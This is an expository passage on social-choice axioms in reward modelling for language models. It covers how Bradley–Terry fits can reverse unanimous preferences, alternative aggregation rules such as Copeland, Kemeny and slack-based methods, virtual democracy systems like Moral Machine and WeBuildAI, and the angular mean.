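In this example, all voters prefer a direction (x, y) exactly when x is negative and y is greater than −x. The limit vector assigns 0.47x to such a direction, which is negative, so it reverses every unanimous preference in the feature space, including those between candidates that nobody has judged. At e = 0.05, the fit reverses a unanimous preference only if y is less than about three times −x, which covers roughly three fifths of all unanimous directions, measured by angle.

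The mistake is small for the judged pair, where C beats C′ by only 0.007, but it grows with the distance between the candidates. Suppose two unseen candidates, G and H, have features (5, 23) and (15, 3). The majority voters give them rewards of 28 and 18, and the minority voter gives them −5 and −15, so everyone prefers G by ten points. The fitted reward is about 5.0 for G and 6.5 for H, so the model predicts that a person would choose H with probability about 0.81.

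The reversal doesn't occur in every version of the example. At e = 0.1, the fitted vector is about (0.34, 0.28), and C′ correctly comes out ahead. C′ also comes out ahead at e = 0.05 if the analyst enters each voter's comparison of C and C′ twice. The duplication doesn't change any voter's preferences, so the fitted order of C and C′ depends on how often the pair appears in the data.

The published proof contains an error that doesn't affect the theorem. Ge and colleagues place C′ at (−e, δe), with δ between 0 and 1, but give the majority the vector (1, 1). Those voters would give C′ a reward of (δ − 1)e, which is negative, so they would prefer C and the preference for C′ would not be unanimous. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof uses an incorrect vector, which can be corrected. Replacing (1, 1) with (1, t), for any t greater than 1/δ, produces the intended rankings. The example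 above instead keeps (1, 1) and sets δ = 2.

### Why a small unanimous preference loses

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to the limit on the size of the weights. With one voter and no such limit, the failure would not occur. We could multiply the voter's own vector by larger and larger numbers, making every prediction correct and increasingly confident. The total penalty would then approach zero, while a fit that got even one comparison wrong would have a penalty of at least ln 2.

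In their example, the weight vector being fitted must have length 1. One voter has the vector (0.5, 1), and the candidates are X at (1, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−0.01, 0.01). The voter's rewards are 0.5 for X, 0.005 for Z and 0 for Y. The table compares the voter's own vector, scaled to length 1, with the vector with the smallest total penalty.

| Comparison | Penalty with the voter's weights, (0.45, 0.89) | Penalty with the best weights, (1.00, 0.004) |
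|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.494 | 0.313 |
| X over Z | 0.496 | 0.311 |
| Z over Y | 0.691 | 0.698 |
| Total | 1.681 | 1.322 |

The best vector ranks Y above Z, contrary to the only voter's preference. Putting almost all the weight on the first feature makes the model more confident about the other two comparisons and reduces their combined penalty by 0.37. Misranking Y and Z adds only 0.007, because they are so close that the model predicts a nearly even choice whichever it ranks higher.

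In the six-candidate example, nothing explicitly limits the length of the weight vector, but the voters' disagreement keeps it short. If one voter in three prefers B to A, raising A's reward far above B's makes the model assign that voter's preference a very low probability, and the penalty for this grows in proportion to the reward difference. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this happens whenever the disputed directions span the feature space, because any increase in the weights then enlarges the reward difference in some disputed comparison.

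The condition for the best fit also shows how much influence each comparison has. If there is no extra penalty on the weights, the fitted vector satisfies

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} \Big(p(a,b) - \sigma\big(\langle \theta, x_a - x_b\rangle\big)\Big)\,(x_a - x_b) = 0$$

where the sum has one term for each pair. Each pair pulls the weights along its comparison direction. The strength of the pull is the error in the predicted share multiplied by the length of the direction. At e = 0.05, the direction from C to C′ has a length of about 0.11, compared with 2.24 for the direction from C to A. Although the voters are unanimous about C and C′ and the prediction is off by half, the pull is only about 0.06. The twelve disputed comparisons between different groups are far longer, and together they determine the fit almost completely.

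The total penalty therefore treats unanimity as a share of 100 per cent, like any other share to be fitted. The fitted share may be far below that if the pair is close together or rarely appears. A voting rule with Pareto optimality can't reverse a unanimous preference, however many other preferences that would satisfy.

The problem doesn't arise when only three candidates are judged and they don't lie on a line. A linear reward can then produce any differences among them, so the fit has the same freedom as one without features and satisfies Pareto optimality whenever a finite best fit exists. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a violation can occur with four candidates, because duplicating a single point is enough to cause one.

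### Do polynomials or neural networks help?

The fit can still fail when the collective reward is more flexible than a linear function. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the voters linear but let the collective reward be any polynomial in the features up to a fixed degree. They prove that, for every degree, some set of candidates makes the fit violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The proof requires a penalty function that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. Bradley–Terry fitting meets these conditions. The violations can occur with only two features and three voters. Two voters care only about the first feature, with the vector (1, 0), and the third cares only about the second, with the vector (0, 1).

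For degree one, the ordinary linear case, the construction needs four candidates. Three are at (0, 0), (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75), and the fourth is a near-duplicate of the first at (s, s), for a small positive s. No voter gives either feature a negative weight, so all three voters prefer the near-duplicate to the original, since it has slightly more of both features. But as s shrinks, the fitted vector tends to (−1, −1), so the collective reward gives both features negative weights and reverses every unanimous preference.

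The vector (−1, −1) fits only slightly better than the best vector without negative weights, which is about (0.42, 0) and ranks the near-duplicate correctly. Their average penalties per comparison are 0.650 and 0.652. An analyst who looked only at the average penalty would see almost no difference between a reward that respects every unanimous preference and one that reverses them all.

For a polynomial of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 candidates, so 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. Apart from the first candidate and its near-duplicate, they lie on d parallel lines, with d + 1 on each. Their positions are chosen so that the reward −x − y, where x and y are the two features, gives them exactly the values that free rewards would take in the limit. A polynomial of degree d that is zero at d + 1 points of a line is zero along the whole line. Hollender and Kraiczy deduce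 from this that no other polynomial of that degree gives the same values. Allowing a higher degree therefore doesn't help, and the best polynomial still decreases in both features near the origin.

Their other theorem concerns neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, or zero if the result is negative. For every width of at least two units, the best-fitting network violates Pareto optimality under some finite limit on the size of its parameters. The penalty function must satisfy the same conditions as in the polynomial theorem. The construction again uses only two features and three voters, but the number of candidates grows with the cube of the width, from 27 for a width of two to 1,683 for a width of ten.

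Modern reward models are much larger than this. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of a fixed embedding, and to transformers with a fixed architecture, again with suitable limits on the parameters.

In these theorems, Hollender and Kraiczy choose the candidates after the degree or width is fixed. If the candidates are fixed first, a sufficiently flexible reward can avoid the failure on them. For any m distinct candidates, polynomials of degree m − 1 can produce any combination of rewards. Fitting such polynomials to complete ballots is then equivalent to fitting a separate reward for each candidate, which respects unanimity among those m candidates. But this gives no guarantee for unseen candidates, because their rewards depend on the polynomial's shape between and beyond the judged points.

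All of these results are also existence proofs. They show that some voters and candidates, at carefully chosen positions, produce a violation, but they don't establish how often a reward model trained on real comparisons reverses a unanimous preference.

### Does one label per comparison solve the problem?

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why language models trained with the usual method work as well as they do, even though it breaks such basic axioms. In practice, usually at most one person labels each comparison, so the recorded share for a pair is either 0 or 1, never two thirds. The paper shows that under this condition, reward modelling satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires that a candidate who beats every other by a majority comes first.

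If the recorded answers contain no cycle, some list of free rewards agrees with all of them. Multiplying those rewards by a large number drives the total penalty towards zero, whereas any list that disagrees with even one answer has a penalty of at least ln 2. If there are cycles but one candidate has beaten all the others, the Borda result applies when every pair has one label. Each share is then 0 or 1, so a candidate's Borda count is its number of wins, and the candidate that beat everyone has the most.

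"Majority" here means a majority of the recorded labels, each of which comes from one person. Suppose two thirds of a population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer A to C. If a different randomly chosen person labels each pair, the probability that all three labels match the population's majorities is (2/3)³, or about 0.30, and the probability that they form a cycle is 2/9. So the reward model can satisfy the axiom on its data and still contradict most of the people the data are meant to represent.

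When comparisons have several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair and fitting the reward to the results. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat and satisfies the majority axioms for any preferences. Majority voting would also help a linear reward in the six-candidate example, because the majority's answers all come from voters with the vector (1, 1), and some linear reward agrees with all of those answers. But Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule whose output depends only on which candidate wins each majority comparison must violate Pareto optimality for some voters and candidates.

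Like Noothigattu and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues assume free rewards, as Nasipuri and colleagues also observe. This assumption is a serious limitation because one label per comparison doesn't protect a reward that uses the same weights for all candidates. Suppose 100,000 prompts each receive six responses arranged like A, A′, B, B′, C′ and C at e = 0.05, but in a different part of the feature space for each prompt. Each pair of responses to the same prompt gets one label, from a randomly chosen voter.

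Moving all six responses together doesn't change their comparison directions. For each kind of pair the voters dispute, about two thirds of the labels favour one side and one third the other, as in the original example. The linear fit therefore has almost the same weights as before, about (0.41, 0.13), and ranks C above C′ for every prompt, although all 100,000 labels on that pair favour C′. Free rewards would not combine the prompts in this way, but they also couldn't score a response to a new prompt.

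## Which methods keep the axioms, and do they cover new candidates?

Researchers have tried to protect unanimous preferences by changing the aggregation rule, the form of the reward, or the data. The new rules and the more flexible reward give guarantees only for candidates that people have judged. Balanced data can extend the guarantee to unseen candidates, but the proof assumes comparisons in every direction of the feature space.

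### Counting majorities instead of voters

Xiao and colleagues propose fitting a reward to majority votes, which penalises the reward once for each majority it contradicts, regardless of the majority's size. Ge and colleagues prove that, for nearly every nondecreasing penalty function, this method also guarantees pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards. As with free rewards, scaling up a vector that agrees with all the majorities moves the penalty towards its minimum, and no vector that contradicts a majority can approach that minimum.

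But the fit now depends only on which candidate the majority prefers in each pair, and a linear rule of this kind must violate Pareto optimality for some sets of voters and candidates. The proof by Ge and colleagues uses nine candidates with four features, but the same idea works with five candidates and three features. Suppose A is at (1, 0, 0), B at (0, 1, 0), C at (0, 0, 1), D at (−1, −1, −1) and O at (0, 0, 0). Every linear reward gives O the average of the other four scores, so it must rank at least one of them above O.

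Now consider four possible electorates of five voters. All the voters rank O second.

| Electorate | Ballots | Candidate whom every voter ranks below O |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B O A C D; C O A B D; C O B D A; D O A B C (two voters) | A |
| 2 | A O B C D (two); C O B D A (two); D O A B C | B |
| 3 | A O B C D (two); B O C D A (two); D O A B C | C |
| 4 | A O B C D (two); B O D A C (two); C O D A B | D |

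The majorities are the same in all four electorates. O beats everyone, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A majority-only rule must therefore return the same ranking for all four. Whichever candidate that ranking puts above O, every voter in at least one of the electorates prefers O to that candidate.

### Filling the ranking from the top

The rule needs information about which majorities are unanimous. Ge and colleagues add this in a rule they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats by a majority. This rule fills the ranking one place at a time, trying the remaining candidates in order of Copeland score. It picks the first candidate that some linear reward can put in that place without changing the places already filled or reversing a unanimous preference.

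In Electorate 1, O scores 4, A and B score 2 each, and C and D score 1 each. The only unanimous preference is for O over A. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, it proceeds as follows.

| Place | What happens |
|---|---|
| First | O fails because no linear reward ranks it first. A fails because all voters prefer O. B succeeds. |
| Second | O succeeds |
| Third | A succeeds |
| Fourth | C succeeds |
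| Fifth | D takes the remaining place |

Weights of (−1, 6, −2) produce this ranking, B, O, A, C, D. Without the unanimity condition, the rule would have put A first.

Each test is a linear program like the one that checks whether a voter's answers settle a comparison. With m candidates, the rule needs at most m(m + 1)/2 of these programs, so it is still practical for moderately large m.

The rule satisfies Pareto optimality because every test requires it. When a ranking agrees with every pairwise majority, it also sorts the candidates by Copeland score, so the rule returns it whenever it is feasible. The rule therefore satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

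The rule also satisfies majority consistency. If more than half of the voters rank a candidate first, that candidate beats every rival, so the rule tries that candidate first, and those voters' rankings pass the test.

The fourth guarantee is winner monotonicity. If a voter ranks the winner higher, no rival's Copeland score rises, and no rival that failed the test for first place then passes it.

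These guarantees still allow some odd choices. In Electorate 1 the rule puts B first, although four of the five voters prefer O to B and only one ranks B first. Only three voters prefer O to C, and only three prefer O to D. The rule still puts B first because B beats two rivals, while C and D beat one each.

### Counting disagreements

Kemeny's rule does depend on the size of majorities. It returns the ranking with the fewest total disagreements across all voters and pairs of candidates. Ge and colleagues define a linear version that is limited to feasible rankings. For Electorate 1, it returns D, O, A, B, C, which has 20 disagreements out of 50 possible, compared with 22 for B, O, A, C, D.

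Linear Kemeny satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies separability, which means that if it produces the same ranking for two groups of voters, it produces that ranking for the combined group too. But it loses Pareto optimality, which the ordinary Kemeny rule satisfies.

The counterexample has six voters and 20 candidates with seven features each. All six voters rank candidate 1 first and candidate 2 second. A linear reward ranks candidate 1 above candidate 2 only if its first weight exceeds its second. The other 18 candidates form six groups of three. In each group, one candidate lies halfway between the other two, so the order of all three depends on a single comparison of weights. For the first group, it depends on whether the second weight exceeds the third, for the next, whether the third exceeds the fourth, and so on to the last group, where it depends on whether the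 seventh exceeds the first.

Each voter reverses a different group, so in each group, five of the six voters support the usual order. No weight vector can satisfy all seven inequalities, because together they would make the first weight larger than itself, so the rule must break one. Reversing a group of three adds 12 disagreements, because it affects three pairs and the number of voters who disagree with the rule on each pair rises from one to five. Reversing candidates 1 and 2 adds only six. The rule therefore ranks candidate 2 above candidate 1, although all six voters prefer candidate 1.

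Linear Kemeny loses separability if unanimous preferences are added as constraints. A preference may be unanimous in one group of voters but not in the combined electorate, so combining the groups can remove a constraint. Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality also fails separability.

### Does a better rule help with unseen candidates?

Any of these rules can return a weight vector as well as a ranking, so they can all score new candidates, but their guarantees don't cover those scores. In the kidney example, the linear program of leximax Copeland accepts any long enough vector that ranks the judged patients correctly. One such vector is (5, 2). It is a multiple of the weights (1, 0.4), so it also ranks the unseen patient F above E, although both respondents would prefer E.

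The rule also assumes that every voter's ranking is feasible. Otherwise there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences. For example, if three candidates lie on a line and every voter prefers the middle one, no candidate can pass the test for first place. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then returns nothing, and that checking the assumption requires collecting complete rankings.

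### A correction for each judged candidate

Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and relax the reward instead. Each judged candidate c gets its own correction ε_c, which they call slack:

$$r(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle + \varepsilon_c$$

With enough slack, this reward can produce any ranking. The method therefore looks for the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon} \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \ge \eta$$

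Each majority preference of a over b gives one such constraint, where η is a small positive margin. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1.

If the majorities form a cycle, the method has to drop some of them. It sorts the candidates by how many majority comparisons they lose, fewest first, and drops every majority that prefers a later candidate to an earlier one. This never drops a unanimous preference. If all voters prefer a to b, every candidate that beats a also beats b, and b loses to a as well, so b has more defeats and is sorted after a.

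The resulting reward satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, whatever the voters' preferences are. Computing it requires solving only one linear program. For Electorate 1, with η = 0.1 and ties broken alphabetically, the program drops the majority for D over A and gives the following rewards.

| Candidate | Linear part | Slack | Total |
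|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| D | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |

O now ranks first, which is impossible with any linear reward. Suppose a new candidate has features (0.01, 0, 0), almost the same as O's. Its linear reward is 0.0015, and it has no slack because nobody has judged it, so it ranks below A and B even though O ranks above both.

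Nasipuri and colleagues recognise this limit and propose deploying only the linear part. But the guarantees don't carry over to the linear part, even for the judged candidates. In the table, the linear part ranks A first, although all five voters in Electorate 1 prefer O to A.

The cause is more general than this example. The program gives a unanimous preference the same constraint as any other majority preference. The linear part therefore depends only on the majorities, so the impossibility result for majority-only rules applies to it.

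The program can also produce a poor linear part because it minimises only slack. In one example, a single voter ranks four candidates, whose only feature equals −3, −2, −1 and 60, in the order −1, −2, 60, −3. The program gives the feature a negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs, because this reduces slack on the distant candidate at 60. A positive weight would reverse only two.

To avoid this, Nasipuri and colleagues add a second term to the total that the program minimises. This term measures how far the linear part falls short of the margin η for each constrained pair, and a parameter λ sets the term's importance. With λ = 30, the weight in the example is positive. But the new term also penalises disagreement with majorities, so the same impossibility result applies however large λ is.

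### What the amount of slack measures

The total slack is meant to measure how far the reward must depart from a linear one to satisfy the axioms. If a linear reward can satisfy all the constraints with margin η, the slack is zero. A positive slack doesn't prove that no linear reward can satisfy the axioms, because the margin may be too large for weights between −1 and 1.

Nasipuri and colleagues also give an exact test that doesn't depend on the margin. A linear reward can satisfy the constraints if and only if no combination of the preferred comparison directions, with nonnegative coefficients that aren't all zero, adds up to zero. In Electorate 1, the directions from A, B, C and D to O add up to zero, so no linear reward can increase along all four.

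For the basic program, the total slack is provably at most η⌊m²/4⌋. If η is no larger than about 1/m², the total stays below a constant however many candidates there are. This bound is little evidence that the preferences are nearly linear, because it holds even if every weight is zero and slack alone satisfies the constraints, and choosing a smaller margin reduces it. Comparing the slack with the amount needed without any features is more informative.

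### The Habermas Machine test

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project that used a language model to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written in response to a question. The researchers pooled 500 randomly chosen elections, which gave 2,000 candidates, and used a text-embedding model to describe each question and statement by 768 features.

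The linear part reversed 1.39 per cent of the constrained pairs with the extra term, compared with 1.59 per cent for the basic program and 17.51 per cent for linear Bradley–Terry fitting. The basic program's total slack was about 0.002 at a margin of 0.00001. It would have been up to 0.02 with all the weights at zero, so the features supplied most of the required margin.

The results do not show how well the method ranks new candidates. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same 2,000 statements they used for fitting, and reported no test on held-out candidates. They could have run such a test with the same data, because their sample left 2,210 elections unused.

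The number of features makes this omission more serious. Four statements give at most three independent comparison directions, so 500 elections give at most 1,500. A linear reward with 1,500 features could normally fit any set of rankings, including random ones, and 768 is about half that number. The same study repeated the test with fewer features by compressing the embeddings.

| Features | Reversed pairs, slack method with extra term | Reversed pairs, linear Bradley–Terry | Reversed unanimous pairs, slack method with extra term | Reversed unanimous pairs, linear Bradley–Terry |
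|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

The slack method has a large advantage only when there are many features per election. This could mean that the discarded features contained useful information, or that the method was memorising the rankings. Telling which would require testing it on held-out elections.

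Bradley–Terry fitting did better than the slack method on unanimous pairs in all the runs with 150 to 500 features. A likely reason is that it uses the vote counts, so a 5–0 vote has more influence than a 3–2 vote, while the slack method treats them alike.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Bradley–Terry fitting. Nasipuri and colleagues limited its weights to the same range and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 steps, which may have caused some of the reversals. They also fitted the model to individual votes but scored it on majorities. The study doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model fitted to majorities, which would have been a closer comparison.

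### Comparisons in every direction

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the linear reward and the usual way of fitting it, but change the comparisons used to fit it. Their idealised dataset includes every voter's preference in every comparison direction, with all directions equally common and every comparison of length 1. They prove that the best fit then satisfies Pareto optimality over the whole feature space, as long as at least two voters have different directions. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry fitting and many other convex penalties.

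Because the data are symmetric, the proof can use the fact that a voter's total penalty for a weight vector of a given length depends only on the angle between that vector and the voter's own, and falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose a weight vector reverses a direction that every voter prefers. Turning it towards that direction by a suitable amount, without changing its length, reduces its angle to every voter's vector. Every voter's penalty falls, so the original vector wasn't the best fit.

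For Bradley–Terry fitting, we can go further and calculate the direction of the best fit. If a share pᵢ of the voters has the vector vᵢ, the condition for the smallest total penalty is

$$\int x\,\sigma(\langle \theta, x\rangle)\,dx = \sum_i p_i \int_{\langle v_i, x\rangle > 0} x\,dx$$

where x ranges over all directions of length 1, except that each integral on the right covers only the half that voter i prefers. By symmetry, the left-hand side points along θ, and each integral on the right points along vᵢ and has the same length. The fitted vector therefore points in the direction of

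$$\sum_i p_i\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

Scaling each voter's vector to length 1 and then averaging them gives a vector that lies in the voters' cone and therefore respects every unanimous preference.

For the voters in the six-candidate example, the fitted vector now points along (0.14, 0.47). It ranks the unseen candidate G above H, as every voter does, whereas the original fit reversed them.

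The guarantee covers new candidates because the data already contain a comparison in every direction. The voters have therefore judged the direction between the new candidates G and H. The two-electorate argument doesn't apply, because two electorates with different voter vectors would have given different answers somewhere in the data.

### Majorities and units

Pairwise majority consistency still fails with this ideal data. For the three kidney respondents who value a dependant at 0.5, 0.55 and 0.9 of a decade, the axiom requires a collective value of 0.55, the median, but the formula gives about 0.64 because it averages the vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a general version of this result for strictly convex penalties.

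The fit scales each voter's vector to length 1, so the outcome also depends on the units of the features. Directions that are evenly spread when the first feature is measured in decades are not evenly spread when it is measured in years. Pareto optimality holds either way, but someone has to choose the units. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding space has any natural standard for what counts as balanced data, and leave the question open.

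### Comparisons of unequal length

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate Pareto optimality if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others, even when the directions are evenly spaced. Suppose two thirds of the voters have a vector at an angle of 45 degrees and the rest have one at 222 degrees, almost the opposite direction. All voters prefer the directions between 132 and 135 degrees. If every comparison has the same length, the fitted vector is at 48 degrees, which respects these shared preferences. If the lengths trace an ellipse twice as tall as it is wide, the fitted vector moves to about 41 degrees and reverses all of these preferences.

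Random variation in length does no harm, provided the lengths are bounded and vary in the same way for every direction and voter. An analyst can remove differences in length by dividing each comparison direction by its length before fitting, which doesn't change any linear voter's preferences. In the six-candidate example at e = 0.05, this step alone changes the fitted weights to roughly (0.4, 1.1) and puts C′ back above C.

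Equal lengths don't compensate for uneven coverage, however. If the analyst also enters every comparison between the groups A, B and C a hundred times, but the comparison of C with C′ only once, C again ranks above C′, this time because the unanimous preference for C′ makes up so little of the data.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest correcting uneven coverage by looking for the directions that dominate the data, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Reweighting can't help in a direction with no comparisons. New comparisons are easier to obtain when the voters are written principles, because a language model can judge the same pair of responses against each principle. But the theorem assumes a continuous spread of directions, and they have not yet worked out how many actual comparisons would be enough.

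## Can one predict every voter's ballot and then hold an ordinary election?

The methods so far combine the voters' preferences into one reward and then use it to score new candidates. Virtual democracy reverses this order. It learns a separate model of each voter from that voter's past judgements, uses the models to predict how each voter would rank the new candidates, and then applies a classical voting rule to the predicted rankings. Each predicted ballot ranks every candidate, so an analyst can use the Borda count or any other rule unchanged.

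The two-electorate argument still applies when every ballot is predicted. Two of the kidney respondents ranked the judged patients identically but disagreed about C and the unseen patient D. A learning method given only those rankings must predict the same ballot for both respondents, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. The missing information now causes errors in the learning step, where asking each respondent more questions can reduce them.

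### A million models of self-driving dilemmas

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma offers two outcomes, such as killing the passengers or killing some pedestrians. The dataset has 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. Each outcome has 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as female doctors and dogs.

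Each person's model is linear, with a weight vector β. It differs from the Bradley–Terry model only in using the normal distribution function Φ in place of the logistic function:

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \Phi\big(\langle \beta, x_a - x_b\rangle\big)$$

A car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so the system averages all the weight vectors beforehand and uses the result as a model of society. This model is random, so it gives each ranking of the available outcomes a probability, which the system uses as the share of voters with that ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters, because the outcome with the highest average reward wins or ties under every rule that treats voters equally, treats candidates equally and never penalises a candidate for moving up a ballot.

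The rules agree because averaging has already removed the disagreement between voters. As with Dai and Fleisig's condition on average rewards, one voter with a long weight vector can outweigh two who disagree with them, and every rule then selects the outcome that one voter prefers.

The outcome in such cases depends on the lengths of the weight vectors, and 14 answers provide little information about them. With 23 weights, some vector will often fit all of a person's answers, and maximum likelihood alone then puts no limit on its length.

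In simulations with 20 voters, ten features and five candidates per decision, the learned models picked the same Borda winner as the true models 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent after 100. On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2 per cent of decisions between two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of decisions among ten. These last two figures compare two ways of using the same predictions, so they don't measure how well the predictions match what the 1.3 million people would have chosen, which, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows.

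Averaging does keep decisions consistent with each other, because any two outcomes always have the same order under a single reward. In separate Borda elections, removing one candidate can change the order of the others, as in Arrow's example of the candidate who dies.

### Distributing donated food

A system can predict every ballot separately when there are few voters and no hurry. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues did this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. According to *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), the participants were three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers.

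Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, described by seven features such as the distance from the donor and the time since the last donation. Many answered about 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted pairwise choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks hundreds of organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The stakeholders themselves chose how much weight each of the four groups should have. The system recommends recipients to a human dispatcher and explains each recommendation by showing how each group ranked the recipient and which features make it stand out.

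In a test on historical donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Lee and colleagues also report that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, but they caution that the method of building a model may influence the beliefs it elicits.

### Which voting rules withstand prediction errors?

A model that is 90 per cent accurate still gets one comparison in ten wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules would usually give the same result on predicted ballots as on the true ones. They assume that each predicted ranking σ is a random distortion of that voter's true ranking σ*, following a model that Colin Mallows proposed in 1957:

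$$\Pr(\sigma \mid \sigma^*) \propto \varphi^{\,d(\sigma, \sigma^*)}$$

Here d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and φ is between 0 and 1. A smaller φ means fewer errors. Two candidates next to each other in the true ranking swap places with probability φ/(1 + φ), while candidates far apart almost never do.

This difference can reverse the result under any rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency. Suppose 600 voters rank ten candidates with X first and Y second, and 400 rank Y first and X last, with the other eight in the same order on every ballot. X beats Y by 600 to 400. Let φ be 1/4, so that the prediction swaps neighbours one time in five. Among the 600, about 120 predicted ballots will put Y above X. Among the 400, almost none will put X above Y, because the probability of that error is about one in 40,000. Y therefore wins the predicted vote by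 about 520 to 480, and a majority-consistent rule puts Y first. Kahng and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur for any φ, and that in these cases adding voters makes the reversal more certain.

The Borda count is robust to prediction errors. If two candidates' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the probability that these errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. In the example, Y has an average score of 8.4 and X has 5.4, so the Borda count puts Y first on both the true and the predicted ballots, even though the majority prefers X. This robustness therefore doesn't help someone who thinks X should win.

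In simulations with 100 voters and 40 candidates, the Borda count reversed no pairs of candidates for φ up to 0.3 when the voters' true rankings were similar. With noisier predictions, the errors were mostly between candidates with similar Borda scores.

The theorem also assumes that the errors for different voters are independent. A missing feature would violate this assumption. If every participant cared whether a food pantry had a refrigerator, and the seven features didn't include that, all the models could make the same mistake about the same pantry, and adding more voters would not cancel it out.

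### A single wrong ballot can override everyone

The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality on the ballots it receives. When those ballots are predictions, this doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality for the voters' real preferences. Suppose three voters must rank four new kidney patients. Voters 1 and 2 value a dependant as much as nine extra years of life, and their models have learned this correctly. Voter 3 values a dependant as much as six extra years, but the model's estimate is three.

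| Patient | Years gained | Dependants | Score for voters 1 and 2 | True score for voter 3 | Predicted score for voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 37 | 28 | 19 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 29 | 26 | 23 |
| C | 19 | 1 | 28 | 25 | 22 |
| D | 21 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

All three voters rank the patients A, B, C, D. The models predict two of these ballots correctly, but they predict B, C, D, A for voter 3. B gets seven Borda points and A gets six, so B comes first although every voter prefers A. This happens even though the models predict 15 of the 18 pairwise preferences correctly. A majority-consistent rule would have kept A first, because two of the three predicted ballots rank A first, so the Borda count isn't always the safer choice in a small electorate.

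In larger groups, Pareto optimality will rarely apply to the predicted ballots. If 23 people all prefer a to b and each model has an independent 90 per cent chance of predicting this, the probability that all 23 predicted ballots show this preference is only about 9 per cent. A rule will usually still put a first, because about 90 per cent of the ballots support it, but Pareto optimality no longer requires it to.

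### Fair shares over many decisions

A group that will make thousands of similar decisions may prefer a fixed reward to holding an election each time, since everyone can inspect the reward's weights. But a fixed rule can overrule the same people every time. Suppose 60 per cent of voters have the vector v and 40 per cent have the opposite vector, −v. The average is 0.2v, which ranks everything as the majority does, so the minority disagrees with the order of every pair.

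*The End Justifies the Mean* proposes a standard called individual proportionality. If a share α of the voters have the same vector, the collective ranking should agree with their ranking on at least a share α of all pairs, averaged over many batches of candidates. This conflicts with pairwise majority consistency, which would require ranking by v in the 60–40 example and give the minority no influence.

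The paper's rule, the angular mean, chooses the vector θ that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{ang}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \alpha_i \,\angle(\theta, \theta_i)^2$$

Two weight vectors order a pair of candidates differently when the pair's comparison direction lies between the vectors' two boundaries. If all directions are equally likely, the probability of this is the angle between the vectors divided by 180 degrees. In the 60–40 example, the angular mean is 72 degrees from v and 108 degrees from −v, so it agrees with the majority on 60 per cent of pairs and with the minority on 40 per cent. The paper proves that the rule achieves individual proportionality for any number of voters and features, as long as the candidates' distribution is symmetric in every direction.

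The angular mean also respects every unanimous preference in the feature space, for the same reason that a fit to comparisons in every direction does. A vector that failed to respect a unanimous preference could be rotated closer to every voter's vector.

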